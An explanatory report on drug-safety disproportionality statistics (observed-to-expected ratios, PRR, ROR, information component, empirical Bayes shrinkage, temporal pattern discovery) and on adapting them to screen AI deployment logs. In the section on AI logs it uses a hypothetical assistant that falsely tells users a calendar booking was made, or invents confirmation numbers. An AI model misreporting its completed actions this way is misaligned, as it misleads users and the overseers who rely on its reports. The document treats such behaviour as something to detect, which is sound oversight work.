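# Screening AI deployment logs with observed-to-expected counts from drug safety

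## What does it mean to compare observed and expected counts?

Disproportionality analysis is a statistical method that drug regulators use to find possible side effects in very large collections of records. An analyst counts the records that mention both a given drug and a given medical event (the observed count, O), then calculates how many would mention both if the drug and the event were unrelated (the expected count, E). If O/E is well above 1, the drug and the event appear together more often than the rest of the data would predict, and the pair may deserve a closer look.

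People looked for heavily reported pairs of drug and event before they used computers to do it. *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), a handbook from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), starts its history in 1968 with a cabinet for Canada's national reporting system. The cabinet had a slot for every combination of drug and event, and coloured tabs on the reports of severe or unusual events made a crowded slot easy to see. But a slot can also fill up because the drug sells well or because the event is common, like a headache, and the expected count corrects for this.

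### Why regulators keep watching a drug after approval

Most new drugs go on sale after a few thousand patients have taken them. That is usually enough to show whether a drug works and what its common side effects are, but too few to reliably reveal rare ones. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it. Among 3,000 trial patients, there would be 0.3 cases on average, and about three times in four there would be none. CIOMS adds that trials are too short to reveal effects with a long delay, such as cancer. Trial patients also tend to have fewer other illnesses and take fewer other medicines than the people who are later prescribed the drug in ordinary care.

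Many countries set up reporting systems in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. These systems collect spontaneous reports, a term from pharmacovigilance (the science of detecting and preventing harm from medicines). The CIOMS (2025) glossary defines a spontaneous report as an unsolicited message from a health professional or a consumer to a company or an authority, describing one or more suspected reactions in a patient. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, held about 42.4 million reports and the American database, FAERS, held 26.3 million. About 11.1 million reports were in both.

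Doctors and insurers keep health records for treatment and billing, whether or not anything goes wrong. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) compares spontaneous reports to a glimpse through a keyhole, because a report usually covers little beyond the day of the reaction, and people who took the drug and stayed well send no report. A database of health records includes those people, along with patients who had the event without taking the drug. But insurance data typically lack smoking habits and body weight, often omit medicines given in hospital, and contain diagnosis codes recorded mainly for billing.

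### The table and the expected count

The calculation starts with four counts. The table below shows them for an invented database of 10,000 spontaneous reports, sorted by whether they mention drug X and whether they mention event Y.

| | Event Y | Other events only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug X** | 25 | 175 | 200 |
| **Other drugs only** | 475 | 9,325 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

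The observed count is the 25 in the top left cell. The expected count comes from the totals alone. Drug X appears in 200 of the 10,000 reports, which is 2%. If it had no connection with event Y, it ought to appear in about 2% of the event Y reports as well, and 2% of 500 is 10. In general:

E = (row total × column total) / grand total

The expected count here is (200 × 500) / 10,000 = 10, so O/E is 25 / 10 = 2.5. *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Carfilzomib*, an analysis of American reports on a cancer drug, uses the same formula. The formula assumes statistical independence, which means that the probability of a report mentioning both things is the product of the two separate probabilities. That product is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 10 reports in 10,000.

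The word "expected" can mislead, because the 10 is calculated from the totals by assuming that the drug and the event are independent, and is not a forecast. CIOMS concedes that no one can say what is truly expected in a database with so many gaps. The expected count also depends on reports that have nothing to do with drug X. Suppose newspapers link event Y to another drug, and 2,500 new reports of that pair come in. The total for event Y rises to 3,000 and the grand total to 12,500, so E for drug X rises from 10 to 48 and its ratio drops from 2.5 to about 0.5, even though nothing has happened to drug X or the people taking it. In pharmacovigilance this is called masking, and it is the simplest case of a ratio changing because the expected count changed.

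O/E also can't exceed the grand total divided by the row total, because the observed count can't exceed the column total. This limit is 50 for drug X, which is too high to matter much, but it would be 2 for a drug that appeared in half of all reports, however strong its effect. Some measures avoid the limit by comparing the drug only with the other drugs. One of them, the proportional reporting ratio, divides 25/200 by 475/9,800 and gives about 2.6 for drug X.

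The contents of the cells matter more than the choice of formula. In a table of spontaneous reports, "other events only" covers people who had some other bad reaction, since people with no reaction are absent. Suppose drugs X and Z have 100,000 users each, and 25 users of each drug suffer event Y and report it. Drug X does little other harm and collects 200 reports in all. Drug Z also often causes stomach upsets and collects 2,000. With the database totals as before, E is 10 for drug X and 100 for drug Z, so the ratios are 2.5 and 0.25, although users of both drugs had the same risk of event Y. A table built from health records can include all patients, sick or well, and would give both drugs the same expected count. This is one reason the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns users of its public database that reports cannot be used to determine how often a side effect occurs.

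### What a ratio above 1 can mean

A high ratio is not necessarily a signal. CIOMS currently defines a signal as information from one or more sources that suggests a possible new causal link between a treatment and a harmful or beneficial event, or something new about a known link, and that someone judges likely enough to be worth checking. It has a separate term, "statistic of disproportionate reporting", for a number that has only passed a preset threshold. Suling and Pigeot call the statistical result alone a signal, while the review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* distinguishes the statistical result, the signal and the actual risk to patients. In this report, a signal is a statistical or clinical hint that justifies an investigation but does not establish a cause.

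Drug X may of course cause event Y. There are at least three other ways to arrive at 2.5.

One is confounding, where the people who take a drug differ from other patients in a way that affects the event. Doctors give heart drugs to people with bad hearts, so heart attacks will accompany those drugs more often than independence predicts. This could happen even if the drug prevents some heart attacks. A second medicine that patients often take with the first can also confound the comparison.

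Recording habits can also raise the ratio. The comparison assumes that doctors and patients under-report a given reaction to about the same extent for every drug, and CIOMS admits that counter-examples are easy to find. News coverage can prompt many reports about one drug. Duplicates are also common, because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same case. Two or three duplicates among 25 reports change the ratio little, but if a drug-reaction pair has only three reports, all three may concern one person.

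Chance also affects the ratio, most of all when the counts are small. CIOMS gives the example of early reports on suprofen, a painkiller. During 1983, reports of other events under suprofen and of back pain under other drugs gradually raised the expected count for suprofen with back pain. The observed count stayed at zero, so the ratio was below 1. Late that year, when the database held only 46 suprofen reports, a single report of back pain under suprofen lifted the ratio above 1.

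The number of comparisons makes the problem worse. A database with 15,000 drug names and 16,000 event terms has 240 million possible drug-event pairs. If a pair has an expected count of 0.1 and its reports arrive at random (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events), it has about a 10% chance of getting at least one report, which would make its ratio 10 or more. A million such pairs would produce about 95,000 ratios that high by chance alone. An observed count of at least 25 against an expected 10 is much less likely to occur by chance, at roughly 1 in 21,000, but a million pairs with that expected count would still produce close to 50. For this reason, most screening systems use some form of shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards "no association" when few records support it.

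People cannot tell from a ratio, even a shrunken one, which of these explanations is right. They have to read the reports and look for other evidence. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential signals from its database, and the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a drug's appearance on the list means only that an evaluation is under way. Some evaluations lead to a new warning or a withdrawal, and others lead to no action.

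### From drug reports to AI logs

A deployment log stores records of an AI system in real use. It typically contains users' prompts, the system's replies, any calls to outside tools such as a web search or a calendar, settings such as the model version, and timestamps. A record may cover one exchange or a whole task.

The owner of an AI deployment log is somewhat like a regulator after a drug is approved. Developers test a system before release, but mostly on situations that someone thought of, and afterwards far more people use it in combinations that no tester tried. Searching the log for a suspected fault is fairly straightforward, but finding a fault that nobody has imagined is harder. Suppose an assistant with access to a calendar sometimes tells users that a meeting is booked when the log shows no booking. Calendar requests are ordinary, and false statements about finished work may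 turn up with other tools too, but the two occur together unusually often. Hardly anyone would think to search for that combination, so it helps to screen every pair, which doesn't require anyone to guess the fault first.

In principle, the table is easy to apply to deployment logs. The drug becomes a setting, which is the condition whose effect the log's owner wants to screen (a model version, a tool, a type of task). The event becomes a behaviour label, which marks that a record contains a certain behaviour. Suppose a log has 400,000 records, of which 10,000 involve the calendar tool and 800 carry the label "states that an action was done when it was not". The expected number of records with both, E, is (10,000 × 800) / 400,000 = 20. If 60 records have both, O/E is 3.

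A log seems better than a collection of spontaneous reports in one respect, because it also contains the exchanges in which nothing went wrong, as health records do. But nobody has marked which of its records show harm, or which links between settings and behaviours are real. Drug databases share part of this problem, since no one knows in advance which of a new drug's suspected effects are genuine, but each spontaneous report at least names a reaction that someone suspected. With a log, someone must decide which behaviours to label, and then label them, before the table has any columns. A database of reports also covers thousands of drugs, whereas one model version may well account for half of a log, in which case its ratio could not exceed 2. Finally, users, tasks, models or labelling may drift over time, which could leave the expected count of 20 describing a system that no longer exists.

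No published study appears to have applied the shrunken statistics of drug safety to an AI deployment log. The evidence has to come from medicine, where the method has a long record, and from related methods that researchers have tried on AI transcripts. It has to show whether the comparison still picks out pairs worth investigating when each pair is a setting and a behaviour instead of a drug and an event, and whether a log can provide an expected count accurate enough for the comparison.

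## How do the statistics guard against false alarms from small counts?

Most drug-event pairs have very few reports. In *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, Norén (2005) counted about 30 million possible drug-reaction pairs in the World Health Organization's database, which then held 3.5 million reports. Only about 600,000 of those pairs had ever appeared on a report. These had a median of two reports, and only 15% had more than ten. With counts this low, one extra report can double a ratio, so the choice of statistic matters much more than it did for drug X, which had 25 reports.

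### Four measures from one table

Analysts usually call the four cells of the table a, b, c and d. In the invented database, a is 25 reports (drug X with event Y), b is 175 (drug X with other events only), c is 475 (event Y with other drugs only) and d is 9,325 (neither). The total, N, is 10,000.

| Measure | Formula | Drug X, event Y |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio (PRR) | [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] | 2.58 |
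| Reporting odds ratio (ROR) | (a / b) / (c / d) | 2.80 |
| O/E ratio | a / [(a + b)(a + c) / N] | 2.50 |
| Information Component (IC), before shrinkage | log2(O/E) | 1.32 |

The PRR divides event Y's share of drug X's reports (12.5%) by its share of all other drugs' reports (4.8%). The ROR divides the odds of the event for drug X (25 to 175) by the odds for all other drugs (475 to 9,325). When the event is rare, b is almost as large as a + b, so the two measures nearly agree. The O/E ratio compares drug X with the whole database, including drug X itself, so it is the lowest of the three here.

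*The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* argues for using the odds ratio (ROR). The PRR does not estimate relative risk, which is the risk among people who take a drug divided by the risk among people who don't. The paper recommends treating the database as source data for a case-control study, in which researchers compare how many people with an event and how many without it had taken the drug. The odds ratio is the usual measure for that design, but researchers still have to choose a suitable comparison group. Drug Z in the previous section had the same risk of event Y as drug X but many more reports of stomach upsets. Its ROR is only 0.2 because those reports are counted in cell b. An analyst would have to remove them from the comparison group before the odds ratio meant much.

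The IC puts O/E on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a doubling. An IC of 0 means no departure from the baseline, 1 means twice as many records as expected, and −1 means half as many. With the counts written as shares of N, the formula is:

IC = log2 [ P(drug, event) / (P(drug) × P(event)) ]

For drug X that is log2 [0.0025 / (0.02 × 0.05)], or 1.32 again. Suling and Pigeot explain that the IC comes from information theory. Linguists use the same formula, which they call pointwise mutual information, to find words that occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. Researchers have since tried a rescaled version on text from AI systems. Linguists have the same trouble with small counts. Suppose two words each occur once in 10,000 sentences, both in the same sentence. E is 0.0001, so their pointwise mutual information is log2 10,000, or 13.3, which is the highest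 score any pair in that collection could get, even though it is based on a single sentence.

### Why O/E has a ceiling

As the previous section showed, O/E can't exceed 1 divided by the drug's share of the records, because the expected count includes the drug's own cases. In its white paper on data mining, the FDA describes the inclusion of these cases as an important difference from the PRR.

Norén explains the effect with a weighted average. The overall rate of an event is the average of its rate with the drug and its rate without, weighted by the drug's share of the records. As that share approaches 1, the overall rate approaches the rate with the drug, so the ratio of the two approaches 1 regardless of what happens in the other records. If s is the drug's share and R is the PRR, then:

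O/E = R / (sR + 1 − s)

| PRR | O/E if the drug is in 1% of records | in 10% | in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 9.17 | 5.26 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 50.25 | 9.17 | 1.98 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 10 | 2 |

For a model version that handles half of an AI log (the last column), even a hundredfold difference in the behaviour's rate gives an O/E just under 2, so the PRR is the better choice. The PRR is also limited when the behaviour is common. If 40% of the other records carry the label, the PRR can't go above 2.5, because no proportion can exceed 100%. The odds ratio avoids this limit because odds have no maximum. Norén considers O/E most useful for rare events and mentions the logarithm of the odds ratio as an alternative for other kinds of data.

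### Adding half a record to each side

None of the four measures copes with small counts on its own. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, proposed a simple correction, which in its usual form adds one half to both counts:

IC = log2 [ (O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5) ]

Adding 0.5 to both counts barely changes the IC for drug X, which drops from 1.32 to 1.28 because 25.5/10.5 is close to 25/10. For the two words that appeared together once, the IC drops from 13.3 to 1.6. The addition also keeps the IC finite when O is zero, where the logarithm of O/E would be undefined.

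Adding 0.5 to both O and E has a Bayesian interpretation. Before looking at a pair, the analyst assumes that its true ratio comes from a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for positive quantities. A shape and a rate define each curve, and the mean is the shape divided by the rate. Here both are 0.5, so the mean is 1, or no association. The analyst also assumes that the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the true ratio times E. Combining the initial gamma distribution (the prior) with the data gives a new one (the posterior) with shape O + 0.5 and rate E + 0.5, and its mean is the shrunken ratio. R Documentation's *Information component*, the manual page for a free program that calculates the IC, takes the base-2 logarithms of the points that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the posterior. These are the limits of a 95% credibility interval, which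 has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the assumptions hold. The usual rule is to flag a pair if the lower limit is above 0.

A pair with one report and an expected count of 0.01 has a raw ratio of 100. Its shrunken IC is log2(1.5/0.51), or about 1.56, which corresponds to a ratio of almost three. But the interval runs from about −2.2 to 3.2, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine, and the pair is not flagged. A pair with three reports and an expected count of 0.1 has a raw ratio of only 30, but its IC is higher, at log2(3.5/0.6), or about 2.54. This pair is flagged because its lower limit, near 0.5, is above zero.

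The IC alone would not distinguish a pair with a single report from a pair with many. In the previous section's AI log, 60 records combined the calendar tool with a false statement that an action was done, against an expected 20. That pair's IC is log2(60.5/20.5), which is also about 1.56, but its lower limit is about 1.2, compared with −2.2 for the single report.

The next table shows the largest expected count at which the rule still flags a pair, and the corresponding raw ratio.

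| Observed count | Flagged if E is below about | Raw ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | never | none is enough |
| 3 | 0.34 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 16.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 81.3 | 1.2 |

Under the formula in R Documentation, the lower limit can be above 0 with exactly three reports, as in the example above, although R Documentation states that the observed count must exceed 3.

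### Fitting the shrinkage to the whole table

The half-record formula starts from the same prior in every database. DuMouchel (1999), in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables*, used the database itself to estimate the prior, an approach that statisticians call empirical Bayes. The table that DuMouchel screened came from the FDA's reporting system and had 1,398 drugs and 952 events, or about 1.3 million cells. His method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, works like this:

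1. Count the reports for each pair and calculate E from the totals.
2. Treat each count as a Poisson variable with mean λE, where λ is the pair's true ratio.
3. Assume that the λ values of all pairs come from one prior, a mixture of two gamma distributions. This prior has five unknown numbers: two shapes, two rates, and the share of pairs that belong to the first distribution.
4. Find the five numbers that make the counts in the whole table most probable.
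5. For each pair, add its count to both shapes and its E to both rates. Then revise the probability that the pair belongs to the first distribution, according to how well each distribution predicted its count.
6. Report the geometric mean of the resulting posterior, called the EBGM (empirical Bayes geometric mean), and its 5th percentile, called EB05.

*openEBGM* (Canida and Ihrie, 2017) applies these steps to reports about dietary supplements. The fitted prior put about 93% of pairs in a distribution with a mean ratio near 1.1, which is close to independence, and the other 7% in one with a mean near 8. A single report linked a product recorded as "11 unspecified vitamins" to a cardiac function test. The expected count was 0.0003, so the raw ratio was 3,356. That one report raised the probability that the pair belongs to the high-ratio group from 7% to about 35%. The EBGM was 2.63 and the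 EB05 was 0.52, far too low for a flag. The half-record formula would give a similar shrunken ratio of 3.0.

The FDA routinely screens drug and food reports with an extended version of the model, and has plotted how the shrinkage weakens as reports accumulate. With one report, a raw ratio of 10,000 shrinks to a score approaching 1. Scores above 5 first appear with two reports, at a raw ratio of about 10,000. With ten reports, a ratio of about 100 can be enough for a score above 5, and with twenty, about 10 can be enough.

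A prior fitted to the data should suit that data better than a fixed one if the fit is stable. The supplement example gives some reason to doubt that stability, because the standard error of the 7% share was more than half the share itself. When Canida and Ihrie included the empty cells in the fit, the two groups became nearly equal in size, with mean ratios of about 0.9 and 1.4. The final scores also depend on the rest of the table, so a pair's EBGM can change even when its O and E do not. Adding twenty behaviour labels to an AI log, for example, would shift the scores of all the old ones. With the half-record formula, a pair's score depends only on its own O and E, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

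Statisticians have since proposed more flexible priors than DuMouchel's original mixture of two gamma distributions, but CRAN's current guide to the software, *Empirical Bayes Metrics with openEBGM* (2026), still describes the original.

### Thresholds and the number of comparisons

Each measure needs a cut-off. One study in the catalogue of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) flags a pair when the lower 95% limit of its PRR is above 1 and the pair has at least three reports. For EBGM scores, Canida and Ihrie use a lower percentile above 2 as a rule of thumb. In its guidance on signal detection, EMA asks for objectively defined selection criteria where possible, but leaves the details open because databases differ. Objective criteria matter because an analyst who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can flag or clear almost any borderline pair.

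Many published analyses use two measures and treat agreement between them as reassurance. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, required a lower limit above 0 for the IC and above 1 for the ROR when they screened American reports on a leukaemia drug. The formula they give for the ROR is (O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5), which is the shrunken O/E ratio. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of that same ratio, so the two measures were almost certain to agree. For the group of fast heart rhythms that includes atrial fibrillation, the IC was 3.09 and the "ROR" 8.49, and 2 to the power 3.09 is about 8.5. Even measures with different formulas add limited reassurance, because they all use the same four cells. A European project, IMI PROTECT, compared methods across several databases and found that performance often depended more on the threshold than on the formula.

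Shrinkage greatly reduces false alarms from small counts, but it doesn't fully correct for the number of comparisons. In the previous section's example of a million unrelated pairs, each with an expected count of 0.1, about 95,000 reached a raw ratio of 10 or more by chance. The IC rule requires at least three reports to flag such a pair, and only about 155 of the million would get that many. If each pair had an expected count of 10 instead, the rule would flag any pair with 18 or more reports, and about 14,000 of the million would reach that by chance. The half record is too small to make much difference when the expected count is 10.

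If 1,000 of the million pairs with an expected count of 10 were real associations and the screen caught every one, more than 90% of its flags would still be false. The expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs is called the false discovery rate, and some programs let the user limit it. One way is to calculate, for each pair, the posterior probability that the true ratio is 1 or less. The program then flags pairs in order, starting with the lowest probability, and stops before the average probability among the flagged pairs exceeds a chosen limit, such as 5%. PhViD, a program that Canida and Ihrie compare with their own, includes decision rules based on the false discovery rate. But a discovery counts as false here only if the pair doesn't depart from independence, so a heart drug that accompanies heart attacks because doctors prescribe it to heart patients would count as a true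 discovery.

There is also an argument against correcting for the number of comparisons. If the correction requires stronger evidence for every pair as the table grows, adding 1,000 harmless drugs to a database would make it harder to flag a dangerous one. Norén points out that each false lead takes up reviewers' time and may leave a real problem undiscovered. He still considers misses worse than false alarms, because a missed pair never reaches a reviewer.

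Very large counts cause a different problem, because even a small excess can pass the usual threshold of a lower limit above 0. If a log has 10,500 records of some combination and the expected count is 10,000, chance is an unlikely explanation. The lower limit of the IC is about 0.04, so the pair passes, but the excess is only 5%. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate object to significance tests because, on their own, they don't separate the size of an effect from the amount of data behind it. A lower limit above 0 has the same limitation. In a log with millions of records, it would be more sensible to require a lower limit above, say, 1, which means good evidence that the combination is at least twice as common as expected.

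Even a sound threshold leaves many drug-reaction pairs to review. In *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, Bate and colleagues (1998) tested the original version of the IC on one quarterly update of the WHO database, and 1,004 pairs passed the threshold. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions, and 53 of the 307 concerned new drugs. Twelve of the 53 were missing from the standard reference works that the researchers checked. Most of the narrowing came after the statistical screening, from medical priorities and a literature search.

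Splitting the data into subgroups, for example to see whether a pair stands out in only one country or age group, makes false alarms more likely again. Suppose an unrelated pair with an expected count of 100 is split into 20 subgroups with an expected count of 5 each. The IC rule flags any subgroup with 11 or more reports, and the chance that it flags at least one of the 20 is about 24%. An AI log can be split in many ways (by language, country, type of customer or time of day), and each extra split adds more chances of a false alarm.

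### What shrinkage costs

Shrinkage can also hide a real effect, as Suling and Pigeot acknowledge, and this problem is worst for the rarest effects. Suppose the expected count for a rare event grows by 0.02 each quarter and the drug makes the event 20 times as common, so reports arrive at an average of 0.4 a quarter. The first report comes after seven or eight months on average. The third, the earliest that can trigger a flag, comes after almost two years. If the drug makes the event only five times as common, the third report takes seven and a half years on average. By then the expected count is 0.6, which is too high for three reports to trigger a flag.

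Using evidence from similar events can shorten the wait. Reporting systems code events with MedDRA, a medical dictionary that has separate terms for conditions as close as swelling of the eyelid and swelling around the eye. An ordinary IC analysis treats such terms as unrelated, so six reports of one problem can end up as three drug-event pairs with two reports each, too few to flag any of them. But pooling terms into broad groups can also hide effects. Zheng and colleagues found no excess of high blood pressure under ibrutinib when they pooled related terms, although a single term within the group passed the threshold. In clinical trials, 19% of patients on the drug had developed high blood pressure.

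Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) tried an intermediate approach in *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*. Their program scores the similarity of two terms from 0 to 1, based on the terms' positions in medical dictionaries. For each drug-event pair, it averages the ICs of the same drug with every event whose similarity to the pair's event is above 0.3, giving more weight to similar terms and to precise estimates. This average becomes the centre of a prior for the pair. The program mixes this prior with a vague one centred on no association. The weight of the borrowed prior equals the highest similarity score among the terms, so the program borrows little if no term is very similar. The weight falls further if the pair's own reports contradict the borrowed evidence.

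The researchers tested the method on American reports from 2015 to 2019 about 69 newly approved drugs. A flag counted as correct if the event later appeared on the drug's label. The results were:

| | Ordinary IC | IC with borrowing from similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Later label changes flagged in advance (sensitivity) | 50.1% | 57.0% |
| Unrelated pairs left unflagged (specificity) | 74.9% | 67.6% |
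| Flags that were correct (precision) | 16.1% | 14.5% |

Borrowing found 165 label changes that the ordinary IC missed, and missed only three that the ordinary IC found. It was also about five months faster on average, but that average includes effects that only one method caught. For those, the researchers used the first quarter of 2020 as the other method's detection date. Both methods caught 1,167 effects, about 70% of them in the same quarter as each other.

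At the usual threshold (a lower limit above 0), borrowing raised sensitivity but lowered specificity by slightly more, so it mostly brought earlier detection but also more false alarms. That may be acceptable in the first years after a drug's approval, when the method did best. With a stricter threshold (a lower limit above 1), borrowing did slightly better on sensitivity and specificity combined.

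The choice of terms to borrow from clearly affected the results. When Haguinet and colleagues borrowed equally from all terms in the same broad MedDRA group, sensitivity was 55.6% and specificity was lower than with similarity scores. For one drug, the group that contained meningitis also contained pneumonia and the common cold, which diluted the estimate. The similarity scores gave most weight to bacterial and aseptic meningitis, and the lower limit stayed above 0 from the first quarter.

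Similar behaviour labels in an AI log could share evidence in the same way. "States that an action was done when it was not" is presumably similar to "invents a confirmation number", and two or three records of each might together be enough. But the similarity scores in the drug study came from medical dictionaries that specialists spent years building, and the owner of a log would first have to work out which behaviours are similar.

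## How is an expected count built from health records?

Spontaneous reports are easy to count because each one is a separate item that somebody decided to write. A patient's health record is a running list of prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays that may cover decades, so an analyst has to divide it into units before counting. The expected count depends on how the analyst divides the record, and a bad choice can make a harmless drug look dangerous or protective.

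The analyst must first decide when a patient was on the drug. Records seldom show when someone took a tablet, only when a doctor prescribed it or a pharmacy dispensed it. Suling and Pigeot describe the usual workaround of estimating the length of treatment from the quantity dispensed and a standard daily dose. Sixty tablets at two a day count as 30 days on the drug, even if the patient stopped after three days. The analyst also needs a rule for how long after a prescription an event still counts. Choi and colleagues, who screened Korean insurance claims, used 12 weeks. Most analysts set one window for all drugs because it is practical, although 12 weeks is far too long for an allergic reaction that starts within minutes and too short for cancer.

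### Four ways to fill the table

Take an imaginary patient, Anna, whose record covers one calendar year:

- In February and March she takes drug X, and in March she has event Y.
- In May she has a headache while taking no drug.
- In July she takes drug X again and has no event.
- In September she takes drug W and has a headache.
- In November she has event Y while taking no drug.

Suling and Pigeot set out four ways to turn a history like this into counts. Anna would contribute the following to the four cells:

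| What counts as one record | X with Y (a) | X without Y (b) | Y without X (c) | Neither (d) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event during treatment with any drug (imitation report) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A month | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| A period on a drug, or an event outside one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| A person | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Imitation reports have the same structure as spontaneous reports, so an analyst can run the usual software on them unchanged. But they leave out Anna's uneventful course of drug X in July and the two events she had while taking nothing. They also reintroduce the problem from the first section, where drug Z looked safe for event Y only because it caused so many stomach upsets.

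Curtis and colleagues treated each month of a patient's history as a report listing that month's events and any drug taken in that month or the month before. April and August therefore count as months on drug X for Anna. Arnaud, Bégaud and colleagues (2017) write in *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare databases* that, under this scheme, a month becomes a report if it contains a drug, an event or both. This excludes Anna's empty months (January, June and December), which would raise cell d from 3 to 6 if the analyst kept them.

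Counting periods on a drug keeps the July course with no event, but a week of treatment counts as much as ten years. Counting persons gives a table that is easy to interpret because it adds up to the number of people in the database, but it leaves out Anna's second event Y and her second course of drug X.

Cell a is 1 in every row. The choice of unit mostly changes the other cells, and therefore the expected count, but it can also change the observed count. If Anna had suffered event Y in April, just after finishing the tablets, only the monthly scheme would have linked it to drug X, unless the analyst had extended the period counted as on the drug. The owner of an AI log would face a similar choice between messages, conversations and users.

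Counting persons gives badly misleading results for short treatments. In a hypothetical database that follows 100,000 people for a year, 1% have event Y, at random times. Among the 100,000 people, 10,000 take a one-week course of an antibiotic that has no effect on Y. About two of them have the event during that week, and the other 90,000 people have 900 events over the year. If the table counts an event for the antibiotic only when it happens during treatment, E is 10,000 × 902 / 100,000, or about 90. O/E is then 0.02, and a drug with no effect appears strongly protective, because its users' events were counted for one week and everyone else's for a year.

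### Counting days

Schuemie (2011), in *Methods for drug safety signal detection in longitudinal observational databases*, dealt with unequal time by counting days. His expected count is:

E = days on the drug × (events on other days / number of other days)

The antibiotic users spent 70,000 days on the drug. The database contains about 36.4 million other days, with 998 events. E is therefore 1.9, close to the two events observed. Anna had 90 days on drug X and 275 days off it, with one event Y in each period, so E from her record alone would be 90 × 1/275, or 0.33. In practice, the analyst adds up the days and events of all patients before dividing.

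This expected count also avoids the ceiling described in the previous section, because Schuemie's baseline comes only from days off the drug. If patients spend half of all days on a drug that makes an event ten times as common, O/E is 10.

Schuemie put this E into DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson shrinker to create the longitudinal gamma Poisson shrinker (LGPS). LGPS won a competition for methods of this kind when combined with a filter described below. Its baseline assumes that if the drug had no effect, a patient's risk on a given day would be the same on or off the drug, after a basic adjustment for age and sex. This is often false, because people take painkillers on the days when they are ill, and a drug's users often differ from other patients to begin with.

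### Rescaling the expected count by an earlier period

One remedy is to check whether the drug's users already had too many events before they started. Norén and colleagues built this check into temporal pattern discovery, which they introduced in 2010. Here the unit is a prescription. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose a window after the prescription, such as days 1 to 30, and a control window before it.
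2. Count the prescriptions of the drug that have the event in the later window. This is O.
3. Find the share of all drugs' prescriptions that have the event in the same window, and multiply it by the number of prescriptions of the drug. This is E.
4. Calculate O/E for the control window in the same way.
5. Multiply E from the later window by the control window's O/E.
6. Compare O with this rescaled E, using the half-record shrinkage from the previous section.

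The comparison with other drugs in step 3 accounts for the increase in many diagnoses around the date of any prescription. This increase occurs because patients who have just received a prescription have usually just seen a doctor, and doctors record diagnoses at visits. Prescriptions of other drugs show the same increase, so E rises with it.

Say a drug has 30 events in the month after prescription, against an expected 10, and 20 events in the control window, also against an expected 10. For the later window alone, the IC is log2(30.5/10.5), or 1.54, a strong result. But the drug's users already had twice the expected number of events before they took it. Rescaling E to 10 × 2 = 20 lowers the measure to log2(30.5/20.5), or 0.57. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 1.04, so the pair still just passes the usual threshold.

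That interval is too narrow. The code that Bergvall (2022) wrote for the method at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre treats the rescaled E as exactly known, although the control ratio of 2 comes from only 20 events. If an analyst allows for chance in both counts, the 30 and the 20, the later ratio is 1.5 times the earlier one, with an interval of roughly 0.85 to 2.6. That interval includes 1, the value for no change.

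Rescaling can be more misleading when events are rare. If none of the drug's users had the event in the control window, the control ratio is 0 and so is the rescaled E. Three events after the prescription then give log2(3.5/0.5), or 2.8, with a lower limit of about 0.8. The pair passes even if three was exactly the number expected before rescaling. The shrinkage doesn't prevent this because it protects against a small observed count, and here the unreliable number is in the baseline.

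Bergvall's program reduces this risk by using two control windows by default. One runs from about three years to one year before the prescription, and the other covers the 30 days before it. The program uses the higher of the two ratios, which makes a flag less likely. The recent window also helps when early symptoms of the event led to the prescription, since the ratio should already be high in that month.

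A single number doesn't show most of the timing, so the method comes with a graph called a chronograph. *Evaluating the performance of temporal pattern discovery* (Lavallee, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. The upper part plots the IC and its interval for successive periods before and after the prescription. The lower part shows the observed counts as bars and the expected counts as a line. A drug that causes an event soon after patients start it should produce a jump in the IC just after the prescription. If the IC is high for years on both sides, the same kind of patient probably tends to have both the drug and the event. A peak just before the prescription suggests that doctors were treating the event.

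The result can depend on which time windows are compared. Lavallee and colleagues looked for rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, in American insurance claims from people taking five statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs). They compared the 30 days after a prescription with the 180 days before it. Only simvastatin stood out, with a value of 0.27, or about 20% more than the rescaled baseline. When they extended the window after the prescription to 360 days, four of the five statins stood out, but that setting also produced many false alarms.

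The control window removes stable differences between patients, but it doesn't help much with something that changes at the moment of prescription. A patient who catches pneumonia may receive an antibiotic on Monday and go into hospital with breathing trouble on Thursday. A control window from a year earlier contains no pneumonia, and the expected count based on other drugs covers prescriptions for all kinds of complaints. Lavallee and colleagues suggest comparing the drug only with others for the same illness, but that makes the computation much slower.

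### Comparing patients with themselves

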